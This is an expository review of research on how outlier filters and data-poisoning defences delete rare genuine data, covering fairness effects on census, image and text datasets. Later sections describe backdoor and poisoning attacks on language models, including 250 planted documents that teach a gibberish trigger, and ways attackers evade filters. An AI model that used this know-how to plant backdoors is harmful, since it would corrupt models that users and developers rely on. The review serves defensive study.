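The results for noise apply when the true outliers were scattered. When the outliers clustered together, noise made little difference.

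LOF's result in the top row shows that a smaller group does not always get higher scores. Removing records at random left the smaller group with enough records to supply most of its own neighbours, but spread out its ordinary records. Its true outliers therefore no longer stood out from the records around them, and LOF flagged more of the larger group.

In the bottom row, the mixed features broke one group into many small clusters. LOF flagged more and more of these clusters and eventually stopped flagging anyone in the other group, partly because of its settings. With 100 clustered outliers in each group, LOF worked best at k = 240. If k had been below 100, the outliers could have been one another's neighbours and scored about 1. But a k large enough to detect a cluster of 100 bad records will also flag good records in a cluster of that size.

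Ding and colleagues argue that these errors can occur without faulty data collection, because real groups can differ in how varied they are or how many subgroups they contain. They cite internet companies that tried in 2011 to block users with uncommon names because they assumed the names were fake. That rule could block many people with real African first names. The simulations used simple bell-shaped distributions and one distortion at a time, so they are better evidence of how detectors can go wrong than of how often this happens in practice.

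### Census, credit and health records

Some evidence from real records is more reassuring. In *Picket*, Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020) built a filter that learns to predict each field of a record from the others. It removes records with unusually high or low prediction errors, the latter because planted records can be very easy to predict. They corrupted 20% of the records in two demographic datasets, filtered out 20%, and compared the share of uncorrupted records that the filter kept in majority and minority groups. They did this for 12 attributes, such as age, race and household language, treating the less common values of each as the minority.

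With random errors, 7 of the 12 gaps were below 0.05, and with systematic errors 5 of the 12 were. That is half overall, although Liu and colleagues report that the gap was less than 0.05 for most attributes. The largest gaps were for household language. For every 100 uncorrupted records in each group, the filter kept 37 fewer from the language minority than from the majority with random errors, and 48 fewer with systematic errors.

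Isolation forest did worse than Picket for racial minorities, keeping 41 to 45 fewer of every 100 good records, where Picket kept 5 to 7 fewer. A robust autoencoder did better, with gaps below 0.05 in 17 of the 24 comparisons and language gaps of only 0.08 and 0.16. It was also good at finding random errors, but much less good at finding systematic ones. Large losses for minorities are therefore avoidable on some data, but a developer who checked only race would have missed Picket's worst result.

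A filter can also affect fairness without flagging one group more than another. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, extended a conference paper of the same title (2023) and trained 26,400 models on five datasets:

- Adult, with 48,844 American census records
- Folk, with 378,817 census records from California
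- Credit, with 150,000 financial records
- German, with 1,000 financial records
- Heart, with 70,000 medical records

The researchers flagged outliers using isolation forest and two simpler rules based on the spread of each column. None consistently flagged disadvantaged groups more often than other groups, though some rules flagged very large shares of the data. The researchers then replaced the outlying values with a typical value for the column, such as the mean, and kept the records.

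Guha and colleagues' main results concern equal opportunity, measured as the gap between privileged and disadvantaged groups in how often a model correctly identifies people who deserve a favourable outcome, such as good credit risks. Repairing outliers made this gap worse in 48.7% of cases and better in 3.7%. It also reduced accuracy in nearly half of cases. The results were more balanced on another measure, which compares how often favourable predictions were correct in each group. On this measure, for groups defined by two attributes, such as white men and Black women, repair helped in 21.3% of cases and hurt in 16.7%.

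Correcting suspected label errors, by contrast, raised accuracy in over 60% of cases and improved equal opportunity in 81%, although it more often worsened the other fairness measure. In 53 of the 60 combinations of dataset, attribute, error type and fairness measure, at least one cleaning technique did not harm fairness. Developers can therefore avoid much of the damage by testing several techniques and checking the results for each group.

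The study is weaker evidence about deletion because it replaced values instead of removing people's records. It also repaired outliers in the test data, so part of the effect may come from altering the records of the people being judged rather than from changes to the model.

### Equalising the flag rates

Deepak P and Abraham tried to correct LOF directly, before anyone removes data or reweights what survives. Their method, FairLOF, aims to make each group's share of the outliers match its share of the dataset. Where LOF over-flags small groups, it multiplies a record's k-distance by

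1 − λ × W × D × V

where V is the share of the record's neighbours that belong to other groups, D is the share of the dataset that belongs to the record's own group, W grows with the imbalance in LOF's original results, and λ sets the strength of the correction. FairLOF adjusts the other distances between groups in a similar way. If LOF under-flags small groups, the correction runs in the opposite direction. With several attributes, such as sex and nationality, it adds up a term for each.

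On four datasets, a mild correction reduced the mismatch between the outliers and the full dataset by about 30% on average, while the list of outliers stayed about 90% the same. A stronger correction did not reliably help more, and on data from a survey about Wikipedia the reduction fell from 54% to 14%. Deepak P and Abraham had no record of the true errors, so they judged quality by how closely FairLOF agreed with LOF, which is weak evidence of whether FairLOF spared more good data.

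The formula also corrects least for the smallest groups. With λ and W both equal to 1, a record from a group that makes up 1% of the data has its k-distance cut by 1% if all its neighbours are from other groups. If the group makes up 25% of the data and three-quarters of the record's neighbours are from other groups, the cut is 19%. Deepak P and Abraham included D to stop very small groups from getting too large a correction, but records in those groups are the most likely to have too few neighbours from their own group.

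A more basic objection is that groups may really contain different numbers of outliers. Deepak P and Abraham reply with luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose, such as their ethnicity. They conclude that groups should share the inconvenience of being flagged in proportion to their size. This argument is reasonable for police checks or extra airport scrutiny, but it works less well for data cleaning, where a filter that ignores real differences in error rates can harm the group it was meant to protect.

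Suppose two groups have 1,000 records each, with 100 errors in one and 20 in the other. A detector that has to flag 60 records in each group will leave 40 errors in the first and delete 40 good records from the second, even if it ranks every error above every good record. Guha and colleagues found such differences in missing values, which were more common in disadvantaged groups in four of their six comparisons. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, FairOD also flagged too many good records from whichever group had fewer true outliers.

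LOF and the other detectors flagged the two groups at different rates even when Ding and colleagues gave both the same proportion of outliers, so unequal flag rates are not evidence of unequal error rates. A better target for data cleaning is the share of each group's good records that survives, which Liu and colleagues used. They could calculate it because they had added the errors themselves, but a developer with real data would first have to find out which records were good.

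## A poisoning defence tested on bird and face photographs

In *Like Oil and Water* (2025), Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues also planted their own bad records, in collections of bird and face photographs. Using small image classifiers, they tested a defence that removes suspicious training images and a fairness method that gives extra weight to much the same kind of image. The defence removed the rarest genuine images nearly as often as the planted ones, and the fairness method made the attacks more successful. They first presented the work at a 2024 conference.

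### Two datasets with a misleading clue

Both datasets contain a clue that usually gives the right answer. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird on the matching background. In CelebA, the other dataset, the task is to recognise blond hair, which only 2% of the men have. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each group.

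| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

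A model that relies on the clue can score well on average while getting the exceptions wrong. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The models classified almost every training image correctly, including the rare ones, but didn't learn enough from the rare ones to classify new examples of them reliably.

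### A filter for isolated examples

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces EPIc, a defence that compares training examples by their gradients. An example's gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better.

1. Train on all the data for several passes.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative examples whose gradients cover the rest of the class as closely as possible. Yang and colleagues chose between 10% and 30% of the data.
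3. Assign every example to the representative with the most similar gradient.
4. Delete any representative that has only itself assigned to it, continue training, and repeat from step 2.

Yang and colleagues found that the planted images that make an attack succeed pull the model in different directions from the rest of their class and from one another, which leaves them isolated. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their defence, EPIc, cut the success rate of one attack from 45% to 1%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. They did not report accuracy by group.

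The filter can also remove far more clean images than poisoned ones. *SAGE* (2026) reports that, in a retest on CIFAR-10, EPIc removed about 9,200 images in some settings where only 500 were poisoned. Even if it caught all 500, at least 94% of the images it removed were clean.

### What EPIc removed

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used three kinds of attack. One created a backdoor, another lowered accuracy on a chosen group, and the third made the model misclassify a few chosen images. The planted data made up 1% or 2% of the training set. For their main tests of EPIc on CelebA, they used a random tenth of the portraits, which would include about 139 blond men.

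During training, EPIc removed nearly all the planted images. It also removed most images of blond men and of waterbirds on land, at almost the same rate as the planted images. It removed fewer of the landbirds on water, and far fewer images from the common groups.

To measure how much this loss harmed the model, they compared EPIc with a version that could not remove images from under-represented groups.

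| Dataset and attack | Worst-group accuracy, rare images protected | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary EPIc | Average accuracy, protected and ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5%, 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6%, 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8%, 94.6% |
| CelebA sample, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9%, 94.0% |

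A developer who checked only average accuracy would have seen almost no harm. On CelebA, average accuracy was slightly higher with ordinary EPIc, but worst-group accuracy was 14.3 points lower. The full CelebA test set has 180 photos of blond men, so a drop of that size means about 26 more of those photos are misclassified.

These figures are averages of three runs. The CelebA gap is much larger than the variation between runs. The Waterbirds results are less certain. For the backdoor, ordinary EPIc's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.0 points, nearly twice the 3.2-point gap. All three Waterbirds gaps are in the same direction, so there is probably some harm, but its size is unclear.

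The CelebA gap also shrank as the dataset grew, from 14.3 points on a tenth of the portraits to 9.2 on a fifth, 3.9 on half and 2.3 on all of them. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call the gap persistent, but on the full dataset it is smaller than the standard deviation of either version. Blond men made up 0.9% of the portraits throughout, so their number seems to matter as well as their share. In the coloured-digit experiment by Modi and colleagues, the share changed instead. Most of the narrowing on CelebA came from the protected version getting worse, from 54.8% to 45.9%. A larger collection may contain more portraits similar to any given one, which would make blond men less isolated, but that doesn't explain why the protected version got worse.

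The comparison doesn't show that EPIc is worse for rare groups than no defence. The protected version keeps every rare image but discards some common ones, which raises the rare groups' share of the data. The protected version may therefore do better than a model trained on everything. On the full CelebA dataset, worst-group accuracy with EPIc was 43.6%. In a separate test with a different attack, undefended models scored between 41.1% and 47.2%.

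There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond EPIc. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, a 2022 workshop study, reports that many of the defences it evaluated increased robustness to planted data but made decisions less fair.

### When the extra weight helps the attacker

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes the fairness method, JTT. JTT trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. Like distributionally robust optimisation, it uses errors as a substitute for group labels. Without any attack, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

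JTT needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training. But 119 labelled bird images or 993 labelled portraits were enough.

The flagged set also matches the rare group only roughly. On CelebA, it contained 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of the set. This imprecision is tolerable when the other flagged images are genuine, but many of them could be planted.

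Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested JTT and a second method, GEORGE, which *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced. GEORGE trains an ordinary model, clusters the images in each class by the model's internal representation of them, and then trains a new model to do well on the worst-performing cluster. The researchers also ran a version of each method that could not give planted images extra weight.

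| Method, dataset and attack | Planted images flagged | Rarest group flagged | Common groups flagged | Attack success | Attack success without extra weight on planted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 5.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, one group | 98.2% | 94.6% | 4.8% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, chosen images | 100% | 96.2% | 5.4% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
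| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

On CelebA, JTT repeated each flagged portrait 50 times. At these flag rates, the planted images grew from 1% of the training data to about 7.5%, and portraits of blond men grew from 0.9% to about 6.6%. Worst-group accuracy was 79% whether or not the planted images got extra weight, so a developer who checked it would have thought JTT was working properly.

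The results for the attack on chosen images are much weaker evidence. Each run had five target images, so the difference between 20.0% and 13.3% is one image in one run.

Repeating the flagged images fewer times didn't solve the problem. On Waterbirds, the backdoor succeeded 20.4% of the time when JTT repeated them 100 times, but 66.6% of the time when it repeated them 20 times.

Still, JTT can be worth using if attacks are small. In another test on CelebA, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues varied how much data was planted in the attack on one group. When planted images made up 0.3% of the data or less, attack success was at most 3.5%, and JTT's worst-group accuracy was above 81%, compared with at most 47.2% for ordinary training. At 2%, attack success reached 46.8% and JTT's worst-group accuracy dropped to 48.2%, removing nearly all of its advantage. The same planted data had almost no effect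 on ordinary models.

### Running both methods together

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then ran EPIc on Waterbirds with the backdoor attack and removed the images it flagged from the set that JTT repeats. If EPIc had flagged only the planted images, worst-group accuracy would have been above 80% and attack success below 1%.

The result depended on when EPIc stopped. If it stopped early, many planted images remained for JTT to repeat. If it stopped late, the rare birds also lost their extra weight. Getting attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points, while average accuracy stayed above 80%. This was one combination on one dataset, so it is weak evidence against combining defences and fairness methods in general. DORO, which drops the examples with the highest losses and reweights the rest, had some success combining the two on CelebA, although nobody had planted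 data there.

### Filtering updates from many users

In federated learning, many users train a shared model on their own devices and send only the resulting changes to the model to a central server, which averages them. The server never sees the data, so a defence has to filter the changes instead. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues simulated 100 users, with ten contributing in each round, and compared three defences with plain averaging.

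- The median defence uses the middle value of the proposed changes to each parameter. Worst-group accuracy fell by 23.7 points, while average accuracy rose by 0.2.
- The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values for each parameter. Worst-group accuracy fell by 45.7 points and average accuracy by 10.6.
- SparseFed applies changes to fewer than 5% of the parameters at each step. In two versions, worst-group accuracy fell by 45.4 and 42.7 points, and average accuracy by 11.0 and 19.0.

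The trimmed mean was a severe test because it dropped four of the ten values for each parameter. SparseFed's figures are only rough, because the standard deviations for its worst-group accuracy were above 20 points. The median result is the clearest, because the damage did not show in its average accuracy.

Every user in these tests had a similar mix of images, so the defences weren't rejecting particular users for having unusual data. More likely, the rare images had only a small influence on each user's changes, and the defences suppressed it. When the researchers confined the rare images to a tenth of the users, worst-group accuracy with SparseFed fell by 55.1 points, but results varied so much between runs that this may not be a real difference.

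### What the theorem proves

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also offer what they call an impossibility result for methods that identify rare groups by their loss. It concerns a two-class task in which an attacker mislabels genuine images from some group.

Let p_g be the average probability that JTT's first model, or one like it, gives to the correct label for images in group g. With only two labels, a mislabelled image from that group gets an average probability of 1 − p_g for the label it carries. Let m be the group on which the model is most confident. The proof assumes that the model is more confident on group m than on planted images from any group:

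p_m > 1 − p_g for every group g

Rearranging this gives

1 − p_m < p_g for every group g

The left side is now the model's average confidence in planted images from group m. The model is therefore less confident in these images than in those of any genuine group, including the rarest. This conclusion only restates the assumption, which is plausible if there are few planted images.

Suppose the model gives the correct label an average probability of 95% for dark-haired men and 20% for blond men. Dark-haired men planted with the wrong label would average 5%, so they would look more suspicious than blond men. But if blond men averaged 3%, the assumption would fail, and blond men would look more suspicious than the planted images.

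The theorem then extends the result from averages to individual images. Let μ_c and μ_p be the average probabilities for genuine and planted images, and assume that both vary around their averages with the same standard deviation, σ. For any δ between 0 and 1, if

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − δ) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2

then a randomly chosen genuine image has a lower loss than a randomly chosen planted one with a probability above 1 − δ.

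This condition is strict. In the first example, a probability of 90% requires σ to be at most 0.017, so the model would have to give almost every blond man a probability within a few points of 20%. That is unlikely for a model that recognises some blond men easily and misses others. If the condition fails, planted images could still usually have higher losses, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

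The theorem creates a problem for methods like JTT. If planted images have higher losses than the rare group, any single loss threshold low enough to include the rare group will also include the planted images, and both will get extra weight.

But the proof doesn't rule out a filter that separates genuine images from planted ones. It relies on a cut-off halfway between the two averages, with the genuine image on one side and the planted one on the other. Under the same assumptions, a developer could delete the images beyond that cut-off and give extra weight to the moderately difficult ones that remain. As with DORO, the developer would still have to find the cut-off without knowing which images were planted.

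Real attacks may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Yang and colleagues studied planted images with correct labels, which the theorem doesn't cover, and found that the most effective ones did not have the highest losses. Deleting high-loss images removed more clean data than EPIc did, without eliminating the effective planted images. The theorem also doesn't cover EPIc, which looks for isolated gradients instead of high losses.

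### Outlier removal that helped a rare group

Removing outliers can help the worst group. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, modified JTT to leave outliers out of the set that it repeats. They identified outliers by how far each example lay from the centre of its class in the model's internal representation. The outliers stayed in the training data with their ordinary weight, which is much milder than deleting them.

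One of their datasets was MultiNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. Models tend to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction, so they do badly on neutral pairs that contain such a word. Over five runs, leaving out the outliers raised accuracy on this group from 75.5% to 77.3%, while average accuracy stayed at 83.0%. On FEVER, which tests checking claims against evidence, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 50.5% to 50.2%.

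Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come partly from excluding wrong labels. They checked samples of 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset. In FEVER, they found 24 wrong labels among the outliers and 1 among the others, while in MultiNLI they found 10 and 4. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the worst-performing group improved on MultiNLI, where fewer of the outliers were mislabelled. Few or none of the outliers came from that group, so the method wasn't separating the group's good examples from its bad ones. The method also wasn't tested against an attack in these experiments.

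### Clustering by gradient

Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim, in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, that gradients can distinguish minority groups from outliers. If a model gets a whole group wrong for the same reason, the gradients from that group's examples should point in similar directions and form a cluster, whereas the gradient from a random error should point in a direction of its own.

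The idea is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight. Apart from a constant term, the gradient for one example is

(predicted probability − correct label) × features

where the label is 0 or 1. If the model is confidently right, the first factor is close to zero and so is the gradient. If it is confidently wrong, the gradient is about as large as the features themselves. Most of the majority therefore collapses towards a single point, while the examples that the model gets wrong stay spread out. Zeng and colleagues' method, GraSP, treats dense clusters of gradients as groups and deletes points that belong to no cluster. It then trains a model to do well on the worst of the groups it found.

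To test it, they corrupted 5% of Waterbirds by flipping some labels and blurring or otherwise degrading some images. They scored how well the clusters matched the real groups, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. GraSP scored 0.75 with or without the corruption, while GEORGE scored 0.28 on clean data and 0.26 on corrupted data.

Better clusters did not always produce a better classifier. On clean Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.8% with ordinary training, 68.5% with GraSP and 75.2% with GEORGE. The results on the corrupted images are hard to trust. The published accuracies for both GraSP and GEORGE match those for a dataset of online comments to four digits, which looks like a copying error.

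GraSP's success at finding groups is surprising because EPIc, which also deletes examples with isolated gradients, deleted most of the waterbirds on land from the same dataset. EPIc may have done so because it chooses so many representatives that members of a small, varied group can easily end up with no other examples assigned to them. GraSP also used gradients from a much simpler classifier, built on features from an existing network, which may have kept the rare birds closer together.

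Tests of GraSP have also used only random corruption, not deliberate attacks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack would have to produce clusters of planted items to get past EPIc, which they expect to be difficult. GraSP would probably treat such a cluster as a minority group and help the model learn from it. GEORGE, which clusters internal representations instead of gradients, had this problem on Waterbirds, where its smallest cluster contained over 90% of both the planted images and the waterbirds on land.

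### Rare images and rare opinions

Each group in the photographs combines a class with a background or a sex. Blond men don't share a set of views, and nobody disputes that a duck in a forest is a waterbird, so deleting these images makes a model less accurate without removing anyone's opinion.

The same methods would treat a minority value differently. A photograph of a blond man is an uncommon image with an undisputed label, whereas saying that an affair is acceptable is an uncommon answer to an ordinary question. The theorem counts an ordinary input with an uncommon label as planted data. If a model can't predict who will dissent, sincere dissenting answers would have the same losses as labels an attacker flipped at random on the same questions, and the cut-off that keeps the photographs of blond men would remove both. The experiments didn't test this, because none of them included labels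 on which honest people disagree.

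## Can planted data be told from rare genuine data?

EPIc deleted most of the waterbirds on land along with the planted images, but that could simply mean it is a poor detector. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that even a good detector can't tell planted data from rare genuine data without assumptions about the data or the attack.

### Hats on cats

Their argument has three premises.

1. The planted pattern in a backdoor attack, known as the trigger, is a feature like any other. Some training examples contain it, most don't, and its presence helps the model predict the label.
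2. Real datasets contain rare features that work in the same way. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tennis balls are such a strong clue that adding one to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball". Antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10. Nobody planted either.
3. Nobody has a formal description of natural photographs that would show which rare features belong in a dataset.

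To illustrate the point, they added hats to some of ImageNet's cat photographs. The labels were still correct and the pictures were fairly realistic, but models trained on them were more likely to predict "cat" when a photograph of something else included a hat. Owners who dress up their cats could have supplied much the same pictures in good faith. If the two sets were identical, a detector that saw only the pictures would have to treat them the same way, so it would either delete the owners' photographs or keep the attacker's. Davies and Gather make the same kind of argument about averages, using six numbers that could have come from either of two samples.

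This is an argument from examples, not a theorem. Khaddaj and colleagues concede that their hats could have blended in better, though they expect more careful editing would fix this. More importantly, the argument applies only to detectors that rely on the examples alone. With a record of who submitted each photograph, a detector could tell the owners' photographs from the attacker's even if every pixel matched.

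### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions and explain how an attack can get round each assumption. The last column adds the genuine data that each assumption puts at risk.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Genuine data at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planted examples lie apart from clean ones in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows this can make them overlap | Small groups that also lie apart |
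| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat | Pictures with a small recurring detail, such as a logo |
| Planted examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker plants correctly labelled examples, which can improve it | Groups too unusual to help with anyone else's examples |
| The features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can plant | Many useful features appear in only a few examples | Everything rare |

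The last assumption supports the strongest guarantees. Some methods can certify that changing a fixed number of training examples won't alter a prediction. But the same number of genuine examples can't alter that prediction either, and a small group may have no more than that.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's support as the set of training examples that contain it. They then write g(k) for how firmly models favour the recorded label on an example with the feature, on average, when exactly k other examples with that feature were in the training data. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

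s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that if the attacker planted p examples, the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in p examples, with strength measured when models train on a fixed fraction of the data. The justification is that a successful attack needs the attacker's answer to become much more frequent as planted examples are added. For example, if models give that answer 5% of the time with no planted images and 95% of the time with 100, each planted image adds 0.9 percentage points on average.

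Accuracy on a genuine minority pattern can rise just as steeply as accuracy on a planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, because one more photograph of the breed quickly improves accuracy on it, while one more photograph with grass changes little. A group's pattern will be strong if the rest of the data doesn't predict the group's labels and the group's members are similar enough that learning from one example helps the model with the next. Minority values could meet both conditions. If people who write in a recognisable dialect mostly give a dissenting answer to a moral question, a model will learn to connect the dialect with the answer, much as it learns to connect a trigger with the attacker's label.

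Khaddaj and colleagues partly accept this consequence. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. That makes sense for security, because an attacker could use a tennis ball as a trigger. But deleting the tennis-ball photographs would also leave the model unable to recognise tennis balls.

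They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, training 100,000 models in each to estimate the strengths. The assumption held in seven. In the eighth, half the data already contained enough planted images for a model to learn the trigger fully, so adding another had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller samples fixed this.

They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the images, or 20% in the difficult setting. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, and accuracy on images with the trigger rose to within a point of that on ordinary images. Where the attacker had planted 1.5% of the images, at least 85% of the deleted images were clean. The main results give only overall accuracy, so accuracy on the rarest kinds of image may have fallen by much more than three points.

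### What a model loses without rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why deleting rare examples is harmful. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species taken from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common, but the rare ones (the "long tail") together make up much of the data.

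In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations appear only once. Some have a true frequency of about 1/n, so learning the one example would prevent errors on about 1/n of future cases. Others are so rare that the model will probably never see another example, and learning the first gains nothing. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind of subpopulation it came from, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise all of these examples, including some that are useless or mislabelled.

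Feldman proves that a model's expected error is at least

lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples it gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In his main example, 50,000 data points come from 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the points are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, a model that could only guess on these points would make about 7 percentage points more errors, on top of the 15% that no method could avoid. Deleting a point has the same effect as failing to memorise it, unless the remaining data predict its label.

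Limiting memorisation increases error more for small groups. Feldman gives an example with two equally varied groups, one with 50,000 data points and the other with 10,000. Applying the same limit to both adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training thousands of models on random parts of standard image collections. They measured memorisation as how much including an example in the training data raised the probability that the model labelled it correctly. On ImageNet, deleting the most memorised 32% of examples lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for a random 32%. The difference in average accuracy is modest, but the damage can be concentrated. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which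 a training image strongly helped the model label one particular test image. Removing those training images lowered accuracy on the test images that depended on them from 72% to 45%, while overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

Feldman and Zhang chose those test images because they depended on particular training images, so some fall was inevitable. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates or photographs from the same shoot, which reflects how people assembled CIFAR-100 more than it reflects rare kinds of object. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), questions how far Feldman's theory extends to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features, a benefit that the theory leaves out.

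### How rare an attack can be

Planted text can affect a language model even when it is a tiny share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

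The number of planted examples needed also stayed nearly constant when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). With GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not show that they would survive the full training of a commercial chatbot. In another test, where the trigger switched the model's language, extra training nearly eliminated the backdoor from one model and greatly weakened it in another. But the extra examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, so developers would have to know roughly what to correct.

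C4, a widely used collection of web text, contains about 365 million documents, so 250 planted documents would make up about 0.00007% of it. They would be over a thousand times rarer than text classified as African American Language in C4. A filter that caught the planted documents only because their pattern was rare would also have to remove every genuine pattern found in 250 documents or fewer. It would keep the dialect as a whole but might remove a discussion within it of one illness or one town's politics. An attacker could also get past the filter by planting 10,000 documents, which would still be about 25 times rarer than text in the dialect.

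Scoring documents individually and deleting the most unusual is no more precise. If developers deleted 0.1% of the collection, they would lose 365,000 documents, at most 250 of them planted. Souly and colleagues warn that defences which look for anomalies, such as improbable words, can raise false alarms because real data also contains many anomalies.

### Looking for repetition

An attack works only if its examples push the model in the same direction, so some newer defences look for repetition instead of rarity. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to collections of captioned images. One warning sign is a phrase that recurs across otherwise dissimilar pictures. The filter ranks every example on six such signs and looks for those near the top of several rankings. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the planted examples and 5.4% of the clean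 ones.

However, it also removed data when there was no attack. People repeat themselves for innocent reasons, and a small community with shared prayers or slogans may do so more than most. Li, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that natural repetition can resemble an attack, and that attackers who know the method can sometimes evade it.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for fine-tuning data that assesses each example without comparing it with the others. The filter computes how an example would change the model, and treats a change spread across many directions as a sign that the example was planted. It caught every planted example in the paper's tests, but on one set of questions and answers, the reported scores imply that between 42% and 46% of the examples it removed were clean.

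The method relies on clean examples agreeing with what the model already knows. This is reasonable for factual questions, where the planted answers contained a malicious link, but risky for moral questions, because a sincere answer that most people reject may also disagree with what the model has learned. Zhao and colleagues did not test such answers.

### Checking where the data came from

Provenance, the record of where data came from, is the most direct way around Khaddaj and colleagues' argument because it adds information that the examples don't contain. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show why provenance may be necessary by simulating an attacker who praises one company over a rival in comments on public web pages. Some pages accept comments from anyone, and the comments can end up in training data.

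Standard filters hardly distinguished the planted comments from real ones. Among pages whose extracted text included the comments, 5.5% of those with planted comments and 7.2% of those with natural comments passed every filter. Removing duplicate documents did not change this. The result is unsurprising, because a sincere person might well write that Boeing makes better planes than Airbus, and a planted comment saying so differs in who posted it and why.

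Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page would reach the training data 0.13% of the time. They compare this with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection. If an attacker reached that scale, a filter that removed the rarest sources first would delete Wikipedia before the planted comments. The effect on finished models may be smaller than these figures suggest. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, their largest model favoured the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests, cut the difference to 2.6 points.

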